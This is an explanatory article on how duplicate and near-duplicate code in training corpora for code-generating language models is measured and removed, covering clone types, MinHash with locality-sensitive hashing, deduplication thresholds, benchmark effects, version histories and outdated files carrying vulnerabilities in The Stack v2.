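# Duplicate code, repetition and data quality in the training of code-generating language models, and their effect on security work and fuzzing

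## How code models are trained, and what counts as a duplicate

A code-generating language model is a neural network that writes source code piece by piece, choosing each piece based on what tended to come next in the code it was trained on. Tools such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code use these models. Much of the training data comes from public repositories, the online folders where programmers keep and share their projects, especially those on GitHub. Programmers copy code freely. *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023) reprints a survey of 4.5 million GitHub projects in which most files were copies of others. Unless duplicates are removed, the training data therefore contains some code once and other code many times.

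How much does that repetition harm a model, both in general and in fields where little good data exists? Software security is such a field, and fuzzing, the testing of programs with large numbers of generated inputs, is a narrow part of it. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) reports a little over a thousand public GitHub repositories related to fuzzing. Removing the copies from millions of projects still leaves plenty of data, but it is much less certain that enough would remain from a thousand.

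### From tokens to a trained model

Before training starts, a program called a tokeniser cuts every file into tokens, short strings such as `while` or `sum` that come from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. Training compares this forecast with the token that really follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right token gets a little more probability next time. The measure of error is the loss:

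loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum, and a token given one eighth adds three. Held-out loss is the same average over text kept out of training, and lower is better. It shows whether a model has learned general patterns or only memorized its training files, provided the held-out files don't duplicate the training files. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) uses the term cross-set duplicates for files that appear in both sets, which make a model look better than it is. Duplicates within the training set distort the training itself, because a file with a hundred copies enters the average a hundred times and so gets a hundred times the weight of a file that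 appears once.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The parameters start as random numbers, and the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text and code. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of training tokens per parameter, far above the 20 or so that would make the best use of a fixed amount of compute if only training counted. Developers accept the extra training because a small model trained for longer takes little compute to run. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 7 trillion tokens. The Stack v2, an open collection of code in more than 600 programming languages, holds about 900 billion tokens, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). A model trained only on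 this collection would have to go through it nearly eight times.

An epoch is one pass over the training data. A corpus's unique tokens are its tokens counted once, however often training repeats them. StarCoder, an open code model, finished its training with about two epochs over 35 billion unique tokens of Python, so this stage processed about 70 billion tokens. Duplicate files add unplanned repetition to the epochs developers choose, because training processes a file ten times per epoch if the corpus contains ten copies of it.

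Many developers follow pre-training with a late stage on selected data, called annealing or mid-training. The task is still next-token prediction, but according to *ReMiT* (2026), data quality takes priority over quantity, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, falls quickly to almost zero. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and the final tuning, typically with less data than pre-training and more than the final tuning. Developers usually keep some of the earlier data in the mix. In Llama 3's case, new data had a weight of 30% and the ordinary mixture 70%, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

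Continued pre-training is further next-token training of an existing model on text from one field, such as code, or a narrower field within code, such as security. According to Tu and colleagues, it differs from mid-training in that it need not preserve the original data mixture or continue the original learning-rate schedule, and the model may lose general abilities as a result. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and some models have gone through both. Continued pre-training is the usual way to make a code model. Of the 23 code models that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* tabulates, 16 started from an existing model rather than from random weights.

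Fine-tuning follows these stages and trains the model on pairs of a request and a good answer. All 23 models in the table went through it. Six also went through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For code, the reward can come from running the program. Duplication is mainly a problem of the next-token stages, because they use text in bulk and the same file can appear in more than one of them. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stack-Edu, a collection of filtered code, appears in both the pre-training and the mid-training of the open model OLMo 3.

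### One function and four copies of it

Software engineers studied copied code long before anyone trained a language model on it, because whoever fixes a bug in one copy has to find all the others. Roy and Cordy (2007) sort copies, or clones, into four types in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*. The C function below adds the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```c
int total(int n)
{
    int sum = 0;
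    int i = 1;
    while (i <= n) {
        sum = sum + i;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

A Type I clone differs only in spacing, layout and comments:

```c
int total(int n) {
    int sum = 0;    // running total
    int i = 1;
    while (i <= n) { sum = sum + i; i = i + 1; }
    return sum;
}
```

In a Type II clone the names, data types or literal values differ as well, while the structure stays the same:

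```c
int add_up(int limit)
{
    int result = 0;
    int k = 1;
    while (k <= limit) {
        result = result + k;
        k = k + 1;
    }
    return result;
}
```

A Type III clone has statements added, removed or altered. Here somebody has put in a check that rejects large numbers, so the copy no longer behaves quite like the original:

```c
int total(int n)
{
    int sum = 0;
    int i = 1;
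    if (n > 1000)
        return -1;
    while (i <= n) {
        sum = sum + i;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

A Type IV clone performs the same computation by another method, and its programmer may never have seen the original:

```c
int total(int n)
{
    if (n < 1)
        return 0;
    return n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

The two methods agree for every n up to 46,340. Beyond that, the product no longer fits into a 32-bit integer, but the loop still gives correct answers up to 65,535.

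People who assemble training data use a coarser vocabulary, and they usually apply it to whole files rather than fragments. An exact duplicate is identical to another file byte for byte. This is stricter than Roy and Cordy's Type I clone, which they also call "exact", because a single extra space makes two files different. A near-duplicate shares most of its wording with another file but is not identical to it. A semantic duplicate means or does the same thing as another in different wording, like a Type IV clone. Deduplication removes copies from a corpus, leaving one member of each group.

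The overlap between two files is commonly measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of short token sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Allamanis uses sequences of a single token and counts only names and literal values. The original function contains six such items: `total`, `n`, `sum`, `i`, `0` and `1`. The Type III clone has the same six and adds `1000`, so it scores six sevenths, or 0.86, which is above his threshold of 0.8 for this measure. The Type II clone shares only `0` and `1` out of ten items and scores 0.2. His detector skips files this short, but the arithmetic is the same for longer ones. For a detector that compares names, renaming is therefore a much larger change than the Type III edit, although it ranks as the smaller one on the engineers' scale. People also disagree about what counts as a clone. Roy and Cordy cite an experiment in which three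 experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones that software had flagged.

Copies matter partly because a model can memorise them. Verbatim memorisation means reproducing training text word for word, or nearly so. Functional memorisation means reproducing the behaviour of a training function in different wording, where a comparable model that never saw the function does not. The comparison is needed because any competent model can write a loop that adds up numbers without having memorised one. Meeus and colleagues test for functional memorisation by running the original and the model's version on the same inputs, and they count the two as equivalent when at least 80% of the results match. The formula above could therefore count as equivalent to the loop despite its overflow. A related problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which lets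 a model score well on a test by recall.

### Why code repeats more than prose

Some of the repetition in code comes from how people write individual lines, even when they copy nothing. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English, a difference of three to four bits per token. The language models behind such figures were small by present standards, but a gap of two to five bits appeared with several kinds of model and across several programming and human languages. Grammar is a likely cause, since a programming language permits far fewer constructions than English does. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, tried to control for it, first by removing keywords, operators and punctuation, then by giving the models the full sentence structure of both languages.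 Java remained more repetitive than English. They also found code-like repetition in legal and technical English and in the writing of people learning English. This fits their suggestion that writers rely on familiar forms when writing is hard or a misunderstanding could have serious consequences, though they do not regard it as proof.

Deduplication does not remove this kind of repetition. It removes copies of whole files, which have more mundane causes. One is the fork, a copy of an entire project that someone makes to develop it separately. Forks alone do not explain the scale of the copying in *DéjàVu* (2017), the survey that Máj reprints, because it excluded them from the start. Much of the copying comes from libraries, which are bundles of ready-made code. NPM, the standard tool for installing JavaScript libraries, puts them in the project's own folder, and many programmers upload them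 along with their own work.

Other duplicates come from code generators or templates. Generators use the same patterns each time, and Allamanis found many generated files among the near-duplicates in a collection of C# code. In a JavaScript collection, he mostly found successive versions of the same file and configuration files that differed only in their settings. Licence headers, the legal text at the top of many source files, repeat word for word across unrelated projects and can make two short files look alike unless the detector ignores comments. Some copying is deliberate. According to Roy and Cordy, financial firms often ask their developers to adapt existing code because it has already gone through expensive testing, and an error in new code could cost millions in a day.

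### Fuzzing in brief

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes and other faults. The name comes from a 1990 paper by Miller and colleagues, whose program fed streams of random characters to other software. Fuzzers today often start with a seed, an initial input such as a small valid image file, and mutate it to make variants. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) lists typical mutations: flipping random bits or bytes, inserting "magic" bytes and doing arithmetic on the values.

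A fuzzer produces raw bytes, while a function such as `total` expects an integer. A fuzz harness, or fuzz driver, is a short program that turns the bytes into an integer and passes it to the code under test. Most current fuzzers also record coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of inputs causes to run. *LLAMAFUZZ* (2024) describes the fuzzing cycle in four steps: pick a seed, mutate it, run the program, and keep the new input if it reached new code. In the Type III clone above, flipping a single bit can turn the seed 5 into 1,029. This input runs the line `return -1` for the first time, so the fuzzer adds it to the seeds.

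Fuzzing also needs a program that decides whether a run has failed, which Manès and colleagues call a bug oracle. In early fuzzers, the oracle checked only for crashes. Such an oracle would probably miss the fault in the Type IV clone, which at n = 50,000 typically returns a wrong number without crashing. An oracle that checks for arithmetic overflow would catch the fault, and would report no error in the original loop at the same input.

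## Finding and removing copied files

### How much public code is copied

The best-known count comes from *DéjàVu*, which surveyed projects containing 428 million files in four languages. Only 85 million of these files are distinct, so keeping one copy of each would shrink the corpus by 80%. The published abstract gives a lower share of clones, 70%, and the version on the website of SPLASH (2017), the conference where the researchers presented the work, gives 79%.

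The total depends heavily on JavaScript, which accounts for 61% of the files. Máj breaks the counts down by language, with comparisons that grow more tolerant from left to right:

| Language | Files (millions) | Distinct files | Distinct token counts | No other file 80% similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| C++ | 61.6 | 27% | 23% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 | 29% | 27% | 19% |
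| JavaScript | 261.7 | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The researchers compared files by how often each token occurs, ignoring comments and spacing, so files with the same tokens in a different order also match. Outside JavaScript, surplus copies make up 58% of the files. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects include a folder of NPM libraries, but these folders hold almost 70% of the JavaScript files. Of the remaining JavaScript files, 89% were still duplicates.

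Teams that collect training data find similar amounts of copying. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, downloaded 137 million repositories containing 51.76 billion files, of which about 10% were distinct. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, included only 607 types of programming file and found that nearly 75% of the files were exact duplicates, which they attributed to forking and pasting.

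Exact matching leaves many near-duplicates behind. Allamanis examined ten research collections whose makers had already removed exact copies, and between 4.7% and 68.7% of the remaining items were surplus near-duplicates. In the permissively licensed part of The Stack, near-deduplication removed another 38.6% of the files and 53.7% of the data by size. The same step removed only 6% in OpenCoder. If that 6% refers to all the files collected, it is about a quarter of the files left after exact deduplication. Part of the remaining gap with The Stack may come from how similar two files had to be to count as copies.

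### Hashes, word sequences and signatures

Exact copies are easy to find. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. Identical files get the same number, and different files practically never do. Huang and colleagues use SHA-256, while Kocetkov and colleagues use the hashes of Git, the version-control system behind GitHub. Sorting the files by number puts copies next to each other. Near-duplicates get unrelated numbers, so finding them requires another method.

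The usual method cuts each file into overlapping sequences of words or tokens, often five at a time, and compares the sets by Jaccard similarity. If we ignore punctuation, the function `total` from the previous section has 21 words and therefore 17 sequences, starting with `int total int n int` and `total int n int sum`. The Type III clone, which adds a check for large numbers, has 22 sequences. The two functions share 14 of their 25 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 0.56, compared with 0.86 on Allamanis's measure. The Type II clone, with its new names, shares no sequences with the original. Even the Type I clone scores only 0.57 unless the software strips comments, because the words "running total" in its comment interrupt four of the original's sequences.

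An edit lowers the similarity between two files less when the files are longer. Replacing one word changes at most five sequences, so two files with N sequences each, all of them different, have a similarity of about (N − 5)/(N + 5). That exceeds 0.85 once N reaches 62, but exceeds 0.98 only when N is nearly 500. Copies of short files, such as fuzz harnesses, can therefore go undetected. For example, changing a function name in two places in a copy of a 60-word harness can reduce the similarity to just under 0.70.

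Storing and comparing full sets of sequences would take too long for billions of files. MinHash, which Andrei Broder described in 1997, replaces each set with a short list of numbers called a signature. A hash function assigns every sequence a number that is effectively random, and the software keeps only the smallest number in the file. Over two files together, every sequence has the same chance of getting the smallest number. The two minima agree exactly when that sequence occurs in both files, so they agree with a probability equal to the Jaccard similarity J. The software repeats this with k different hash functions, and the share of minima that agree is an estimate of J, with this standard error:

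standard error = √(J(1 − J)/k)

Kocetkov and colleagues use 256 hash functions, which gives the similarity estimate a standard error of 0.022 for a pair with a true similarity of 0.85. OpenCoder uses 2,048, which reduces the error to 0.008 but makes the signature eight times as long.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Signatures make each comparison faster but don't reduce the number of pairs. The permissive part of The Stack has 317 million files, which make about 5 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A computer that compared a billion pairs a second would need 19 months. Locality-sensitive hashing, or LSH, avoids most of this work. It divides the k numbers in each signature into b bands of r numbers, called rows, and compares two files only if all the numbers in at least one band agree.

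For two files of similarity s, one row agrees with probability s and a whole band with probability sʳ. A band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the software compares the two files is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

This chance is near zero for dissimilar files and rises steeply around a similarity of (1/b)^(1/r), which practitioners treat as the threshold. A pair with exactly that similarity has a chance of a little under two thirds.

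Huang and colleagues report using 16 bands of 128 rows, which gives a threshold of (1/16)^(1/128), or 0.98. Swapping the numbers, to 128 bands of 16 rows, lowers the threshold to 0.74 with the same 2,048 hash functions.

| Similarity of the pair | 16 bands of 128 rows | 128 bands of 16 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 0.85 | 0.0000015% | 99.995% |
| 0.95 | 2.2% | practically 100% |
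| 0.98 | 71% | practically 100% |
| 0.99 | 99.4% | practically 100% |

For the pair with similarity 0.85, the stated setting gives each band a probability of 0.85¹²⁸, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, of agreeing, so with sixteen bands the software finds about one such pair in 68 million. Under the reversed setting, the probability is 0.85¹⁶, or 0.074, and the software misses only about one such pair in 19,000. The stated setting is so strict that the paper may list the two numbers in the wrong order. Anyone reusing the setting should check the order in the team's released code.

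*LSHBloom* (2024) puts the size of the index that stores these bands at 277 terabytes for five billion documents, and reports that adding to the index and searching it take more than 85% of the running time.

### Thresholds in use

Kocetkov and colleagues treat two files as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeds 0.85. BigCode, the project behind The Stack, later adopted a "stronger near-deduplication strategy", which helped to shrink the collection from 3 to 2.7 terabytes, according to the changelog in *the stack dedup*, although the same release also dropped code whose owners had asked for its removal. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the current successor, draws on 224 million repositories and sets the similarity threshold at 0.7. It also computes the similarity of each candidate pair that LSH finds, which rules out chance matches.

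The thresholds 0.85 and 0.7 may not be on the same scale, so the lower one may not count more files as copies, as it normally would. The first version of The Stack splits files into words, and its description does not mention longer sequences, whereas version 3 uses sequences of five tokens. `total` and its Type III clone score 0.82 on single words but, as calculated above, 0.56 on sequences of five. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the sequence length.

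*Zyda* (2024), which describes a general text collection that includes code, tests a much lower threshold. With sequences of 13 words, a threshold of 0.8 reduced two trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion, and 0.4 reduced them to 1.3 trillion. Most of the documents matched at 0.8 looked very similar, while duplicates across different formats began to appear at 0.4.

Some teams vary the threshold by language. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 bands of 15 rows and requires one, two or three matching bands, depending on file type. By the same reasoning as above, a pair with similarity 0.85 has a 79% chance of a match in Go or Rust, which require one band, but only an 18% chance in Python or JavaScript, which require three.

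### Grouping the matches and keeping one

The software has to combine pairs of matching files into groups. The common method, which The Stack v3 uses, puts two files in the same group whenever a chain of matches connects them. Files at the ends of a long chain can differ greatly. With a threshold of 0.85, two files that both match a third have a similarity of at least 0.70, but files seven links apart may share nothing. Successive versions of one file can form such chains, which is one reason version histories need separate treatment. Kocetkov and colleagues instead remove files from each group so that every removed file resembles at least one they keep. Their rule would keep at least two files from a chain of five in which only neighbours match, while the common method would keep one.

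Most teams choose which copy to keep by looking first at GitHub stars, the public bookmarks that users give to projects. Huang and colleagues keep the copy with the most stars and the latest commit (saved change). Hugging Face goes by stars, then by number of forks, then prefers a permissive licence and finally the oldest repository. The oldest copy is more likely to be the original, while the latest may include more corrections. *Zyda* combines several existing datasets and ranks them instead, preferring the copy from StarCoder's training data because that dataset was built for code.

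### What near-deduplication does for a model

Kocetkov and colleagues tested the effect of removing near-duplicates by training 350-million-parameter models on Python code with and without them. Each model processed 235.9 billion tokens, and every training set already excluded exact copies. They evaluated the models on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval with 164 and MBPP with 500. A program counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@100 is the share it solves at least once in a hundred attempts.

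| Python training set | Near-duplicates | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licences | kept | 11.0% | 27.2% | 11.6% | 45.0% |
| Permissive licences | removed | 13.9% | 37.0% | 15.9% | 54.7% |
| All licences | kept | 13.1% | 36.7% | 17.4% | 53.6% |
| All licences | removed | 16.6% | 44.0% | 23.0% | 61.0% |

Removing near-duplicates raised every score. On pass@100, it helped the permissive set about as much as adding code under all other licences, which made the set nearly four times as large. Near-deduplication cut the permissive Python code from 191 to 80 gigabytes, so with the same number of training tokens the model went through the remaining code about 2.4 times as often, yet it still scored higher. Repeating all files equally seems to do less damage than repeating some many times and others once, at least at this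 scale.

The researchers discovered late that some training files contained test problems. They removed these files from the near-deduplicated sets and trained again, which changed the pass@100 scores by one to three points, raising one and lowering two. The gains from near-deduplication were larger, at seven to ten points. However, the researchers searched only for exact copies of the problem texts, and the models are very small by current standards.

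### Files, repositories and chunks

Software can also compare whole repositories instead of files, as the developers of the DeepSeek-Coder models report doing. This is attractive because files in a project depend on one another, and removing some of them leaves gaps. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 486 million Python files. For the repository version, they joined all the files of a project into one long text. They also tried chunks of 4,096 tokens cut from randomly joined files, the form in which a model receives its data during pre-training.

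| Unit of comparison | Units before | Units kept | Tokens kept (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 485.8 million | 30.5 million | 32.7 |
| Repository | 11.0 million | 7.5 million | 99.5 |
| Chunk | 333.0 million | 79.3 million | 324.7 |
| Repository, then chunk | 333.0 million | 17.7 million | 72.4 |
| File, then chunk | 333.0 million | 8.0 million | 32.7 |

They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the file-level set and another on the repository-level set. The file-level model did much better on HumanEval and MBPP during pre-training, although its training set had only a third as many unique tokens. A third model, trained on the set deduplicated by repository and then by chunk, scored between the two. The team shows these results only as curves, without final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

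After repository-level deduplication, about 52 billion of the remaining 99.5 billion tokens were still in files that matched another file character for character, and a further pass at file level would have removed 68 billion tokens. The copies remained because two projects can share much of their code and still have a low Jaccard similarity. Suppose two projects of equal size each consist half of the same library and half of their own code. The shared half counts once in the union, so their similarity is one third, which is too low for either project to be removed, and both copies of the library stay in the corpus.

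Deduplicating chunks works poorly for a different reason. When files are joined at random and then cut into chunks, copies of a file have different neighbours and are often cut in different places, so two chunks that contain the same file may not look alike.

For single-function problems like those in HumanEval, the evidence favours comparing files rather than whole repositories. These tests don't measure how well a model understands the way a project's files fit together, which is where complete repositories ought to help. Hugging Face compromises in the training edition of The Stack v3 by removing duplicate files and then grouping the rest by repository.

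### Copies smaller than a file

All of these procedures miss a function pasted into an otherwise different file. Two files of 1,000 tokens that share a 200-token function have about 196 five-token sequences in common, out of roughly 1,800 distinct sequences across both. Their similarity is 0.11, far below any threshold in use. Lowering the threshold that far would also treat largely unrelated files as duplicates.

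Such copies are more common in some collections than in others. The highest figure in Allamanis's comparison is 68.7%, for Concode, a Java collection in which every item is a single function. He suspects that the other collections would also show more duplication if they were split into single functions. *Code Duplication and Reuse in Jupyter Notebooks* (2020) examined notebooks, which are documents that mix text with short cells of code. On average, 7.6% of the code cells in a repository duplicated another cell in the same repository, and in the worst case nearly half did.

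Some repeated fragments come from copies of whole files rather than from pasting by hand. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017) found that the ten most frequent blocks of Python code on GitHub were all two lines long. Four of them came from one file of the Python language's own source code, which many projects include. File-level deduplication removes this kind of repetition by removing the duplicate files, but it leaves the copyright notices that Huang and colleagues found at the top of more than 15% of code files. They deleted these notices after deduplication, so the notices still counted in the comparison. Under a threshold of 0.98, a different notice could be enough to keep a short copy in the dataset.

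It is much less clear whether the surviving fragments harm a model than whether whole copied files do. When Huang and colleagues deduplicated chunks after files, they removed only another 0.04 billion tokens and concluded that the extra step was not worth taking. But their chunks were 4,096 tokens long, which is longer than many source files, so the test could hardly detect a repeated function. For ordinary text, Kocetkov and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues in which removing long repeated passages improved language models.

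### Should some copies stay?

Deleting every duplicate may have drawbacks. Programmers presumably copy code that works, so the number of copies might indicate quality. A corpus with one copy of everything gives a widely used library no more weight than an abandoned exercise. Near-duplicates also show a model the same solution with different names and small changes, which might make it less sensitive to such details.

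What people copy weakens the first argument. The most frequent file in *DéjàVu* is the empty file, with 2.2 million copies. In a sample of near-duplicate pairs, most were the output of code generators. Well-regarded libraries such as jQuery and Boost are also among the most copied, but the number of copies depends on how programmers install software as well as on how good it is. Among the JavaScript projects, 48% share at least half their files with some other project.

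Huang and colleagues also tested stars, a more direct measure of popularity. They trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on all their code and another only on code from projects with at least five stars. The second model had lower training loss but did worse on the programming tests. The team attributes this to the filter leaving better but less varied code. Removing all code below five stars is more drastic than giving popular code a little extra weight, so the result does not rule out a benefit from weighting.

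The Stack's experiment is relevant to the argument about variation because it removed exactly the files that differ slightly from others, and the models improved without them. The experiment did not measure robustness directly, for instance by renaming the variables in a problem and asking the model again. Someone who wants such variety could also create it deliberately by renaming variables across the whole corpus, instead of relying on the files people happened to copy.

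Allamanis gives a better reason to keep duplicates, which is that some tools will be used on duplicated code. A program that restores readable names to deliberately obscured code will process the same copied libraries repeatedly, so its training data should contain them in similar proportions. This reason does not apply to code completion, because programmers paste copied code instead of typing it out.

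Most experiments compare keeping all near-duplicates with keeping very few, without testing anything in between. For UltraData-Code, Tu and colleagues keep half of each group of duplicates, rounded up. This step reduced 6.64 billion files to 3.98 billion. Since the rule never removes more than half of a group, at least 80% of the original files must have had a near or exact copy. The paper reports large gains from later selecting algorithmic code, but both datasets in that comparison had already gone through this step, so the result does not show whether the step helped. The rule also does little about the most duplicated files, because a file with a thousand copies still appears five hundred times. A fixed limit of two or three files per group would preserve some variation without giving one file hundreds of times the weight of another.

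## Repetition in version histories

A snapshot holds each file as it was when collected. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, built their collection from snapshots, taking only the latest commit on the main branch of each GitHub project. Such data contains finished code but not the changes that produced it, although much of programming is changing existing code. Git stores the earlier versions of every file, with a message about each change, and newer training sets draw on this record. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a ByteDance model whose training data includes about 100 billion tokens of commits.

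There is some evidence that such data teaches a distinct skill. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned StarCoder on a few thousand commits and some ordinary conversations. The model's success rate at fixing planted bugs in small functions rose from 13% to 27%, averaged over six languages. In Python, fine-tuning on the conversations alone helped much less.

The case for large amounts of history in mid-training is weaker. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained an NVIDIA model on 100 billion tokens of pull requests (proposed changes), commits, whole repositories and logs. They then fine-tuned the model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to write fixes for 500 real bug reports. It solved 60.5%, compared with 59.7% without the mid-training stage, a difference too small to mean much. Adding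 recordings of AI agents at work raised the score to 63.5%.

Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, distinguishes three kinds of corpus. A snapshot corpus holds one version of each repository. In a full-file history corpus, every version of a file is a separate document, and the model trains on all of its text. With an edit corpus, the model trains on each change, with some of the surrounding code as context. In text indexing, a "pangenome" is one text in many near-identical variants.

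### One file in thirty versions

Chopra's example is `utils.py`, a file edited 30 times in a five-year-old project. Each version is about 95% identical to the one before. A snapshot corpus contains the file once, a full-file history contains it 30 times, and a corpus of before-and-after pairs contains it about 60 times.

Exact deduplication removes none of the 30 versions of `utils.py`, because no two have the same hash. Some commit datasets also drop repeated changes, but every edit to this file was different. Near-deduplication with MinHash detects the versions as copies, though how many it merges depends on the edits.

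Suppose the file has 1,000 words and an edit rewrites 50 of them in a row. That changes 54 of its 996 five-word sequences, so the old and new versions have a similarity of 0.90, above a threshold of 0.7. If the edit instead renames a variable that occurs in 50 separate places, it changes 250 sequences and the similarity falls to 0.60. If the rename happened between versions 12 and 13, the software would probably form two groups, versions 1 to 12 and versions 13 to 30, and keep one file from each.

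### How much a history repeats

Chopra measured this repetition in a random sample of 306 public repositories in eight languages, all with at least 200 commits, and in 25 hand-picked mature projects. In the median sampled repository, all versions of all files add up to 19 times the size of the current code. In the mature set, the median is 89 times and the range is 18 to 175. Without files that the projects have since deleted, the medians fall to 13 and 53.

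Chopra ran BigCode's published deduplication script over every version in each history to see what it would remove. The table gives the amount of text as a multiple of the current code's size.

| Text in the corpus | Random sample | Mature projects |
|---|---|---|
| Every version | 19 | 89 |
| After exact deduplication | about 19 | about 89 |
| After near-deduplication, threshold 0.9 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
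| After near-deduplication, threshold 0.85 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| After near-deduplication, threshold 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The near-deduplication figures for mature projects come from only 10 of the 25, partly because some of the largest histories took too long to process. Another implementation of the same method, by Chopra, left 3.1 copies in the random sample at a threshold of 0.7, so the result depends somewhat on the software.

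No published training set uses a complete history, so the figures of 19 and 89 are upper limits. In the mature projects, commits that change a single file, the kind Muennighoff and colleagues collected, contain 17.5 times as much code as the current version, or 35 times as much when each commit is stored as a before-and-after pair.

Version histories repeat so much text because a typical commit adds very little. Chopra compared the files changed by each of about 90,000 commits with the repository just before the commit, and counted text as old if it belonged to a run of at least 64 bytes that already occurred there. New text made up only 8.7% of the text in changed files in the median sampled repository, and only 1.9% in the median mature project. A tenth of the commits contributed about 80% of the new text. Git stores mainly the differences between versions, so a complete history takes up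 only 2.6 times the space of the current code in the typical sampled repository. A model, however, has to process every version in full.

### Which version survives

After grouping the versions of a file, the software has to select one to keep. GitHub stars are the usual criterion for copies in different projects, but they don't distinguish versions of a file in the same project. BigCode's script keeps the first file it read in each group, and datatrove, Hugging Face's data-processing library, also chooses arbitrarily.

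Chopra supplied the versions in hash order, which is effectively random with respect to time. The current version survived for 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the mature projects. These shares are probably this high only because many files have very few versions. For `utils.py`, versions 13 to 30 are in one group, so the current version would have a one in 18 chance of surviving.

If the software keeps an old version, that version may differ a good deal from the current file, because the software links versions in a chain. If every edit replaced a random 5% of the text, only about 42% of version 13 would remain in version 30. Real edits often return to the same places, so the overlap is probably higher, but the old version still lacks every later correction.

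Sorting the versions by commit date, newest first, before running the script fixes this problem. The script then keeps the newest member of each group, which preserves the current version of 94% of files in both sets. The other 6% probably share a group with a newer near-copy elsewhere in the repository. Sorting adds little text. The corpus grows from 2.0 to 2.1 times the size of the current code in the sample, and from 2.0 to 2.2 times in the mature projects.

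### Outdated files in The Stack v2

Snapshots contain old versions too, because people copy files into their own projects and never update them. The latest commit of such a project still holds the old file, even if the original has since changed. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for these files in The Stack v2 using World of Code, an index of more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public repositories. They searched for commits in any project that had replaced a file found in The Stack v2 with a newer version.

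A newer version existed for 17.3% of the files in the full collection and 10.2% in a smaller edition, which BigCode had deduplicated and filtered for training. About 17% of the outdated files in the full collection and 14% in the smaller edition had since received a bug fix, based on words such as "fix" or "bug" in the commit messages. These were roughly 3% and 1.5% of all files. The keyword test is crude, but 17 of the 20 commits that Jahanshahi and Mockus checked by hand were clearly bug fixes.

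They also searched the messages for CVE numbers, which identify publicly known vulnerabilities. In the smaller edition, 19,944 files, or about one in 4,400, had a newer version whose commit message mentioned a CVE. These messages listed 6,947 different vulnerabilities. The true number of vulnerable files could be much higher, because many security fixes never mention a CVE. However, a commit that repairs a vulnerability may also change harmless files, so some of the files counted may not have been vulnerable. Half of all the updates dated from before mid-2020, so the corrected code was available years before BigCode released the collection in 2024.

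About 58% of the files in the full collection had never changed since they were created. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that few people used them, because the first version of frequently used code is rarely free of errors. They didn't test this, and a short file may have needed no correction. They also didn't train a model to find out whether replacing outdated files makes the code it generates safer.

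### Training on the change

Keeping only the newest version of each file makes sense for a full-file corpus but not for an edit corpus. If only version 30 of `utils.py` remains, the model can't learn from the changes that produced it. An edit corpus should therefore keep every version and save compute in another way.

Training on an edit corpus wastes computation on unchanged text. Suppose a commit changes three lines of a 600-line file. In a before-and-after pair, the model can copy 597 lines (99.5%) of the second file from the first. Once it has learned to copy, it gains almost nothing from these lines, but they take as much computation as any other lines.

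*StarCoder* (2023) describes a simple remedy. The developers used the whole file for only 20% of commits. For the rest, they kept only the span from the first to the last changed line, plus up to 32 lines on either side. Even the widest window reduces the 600-line example to 67 lines, about a ninth of the file. The whole files presumably help the model learn where to make an edit.

Another option is to show the model the whole file but compute the loss only on the changed lines. Training then doesn't reward copying, though the model still has to process the whole file. Singhal and colleagues use a similar method for changes that span several files. They compute the loss on the original files and the list of changes, but in the new versions only on the changed lines and two lines around them. This leaves 51% of the tokens as training targets.

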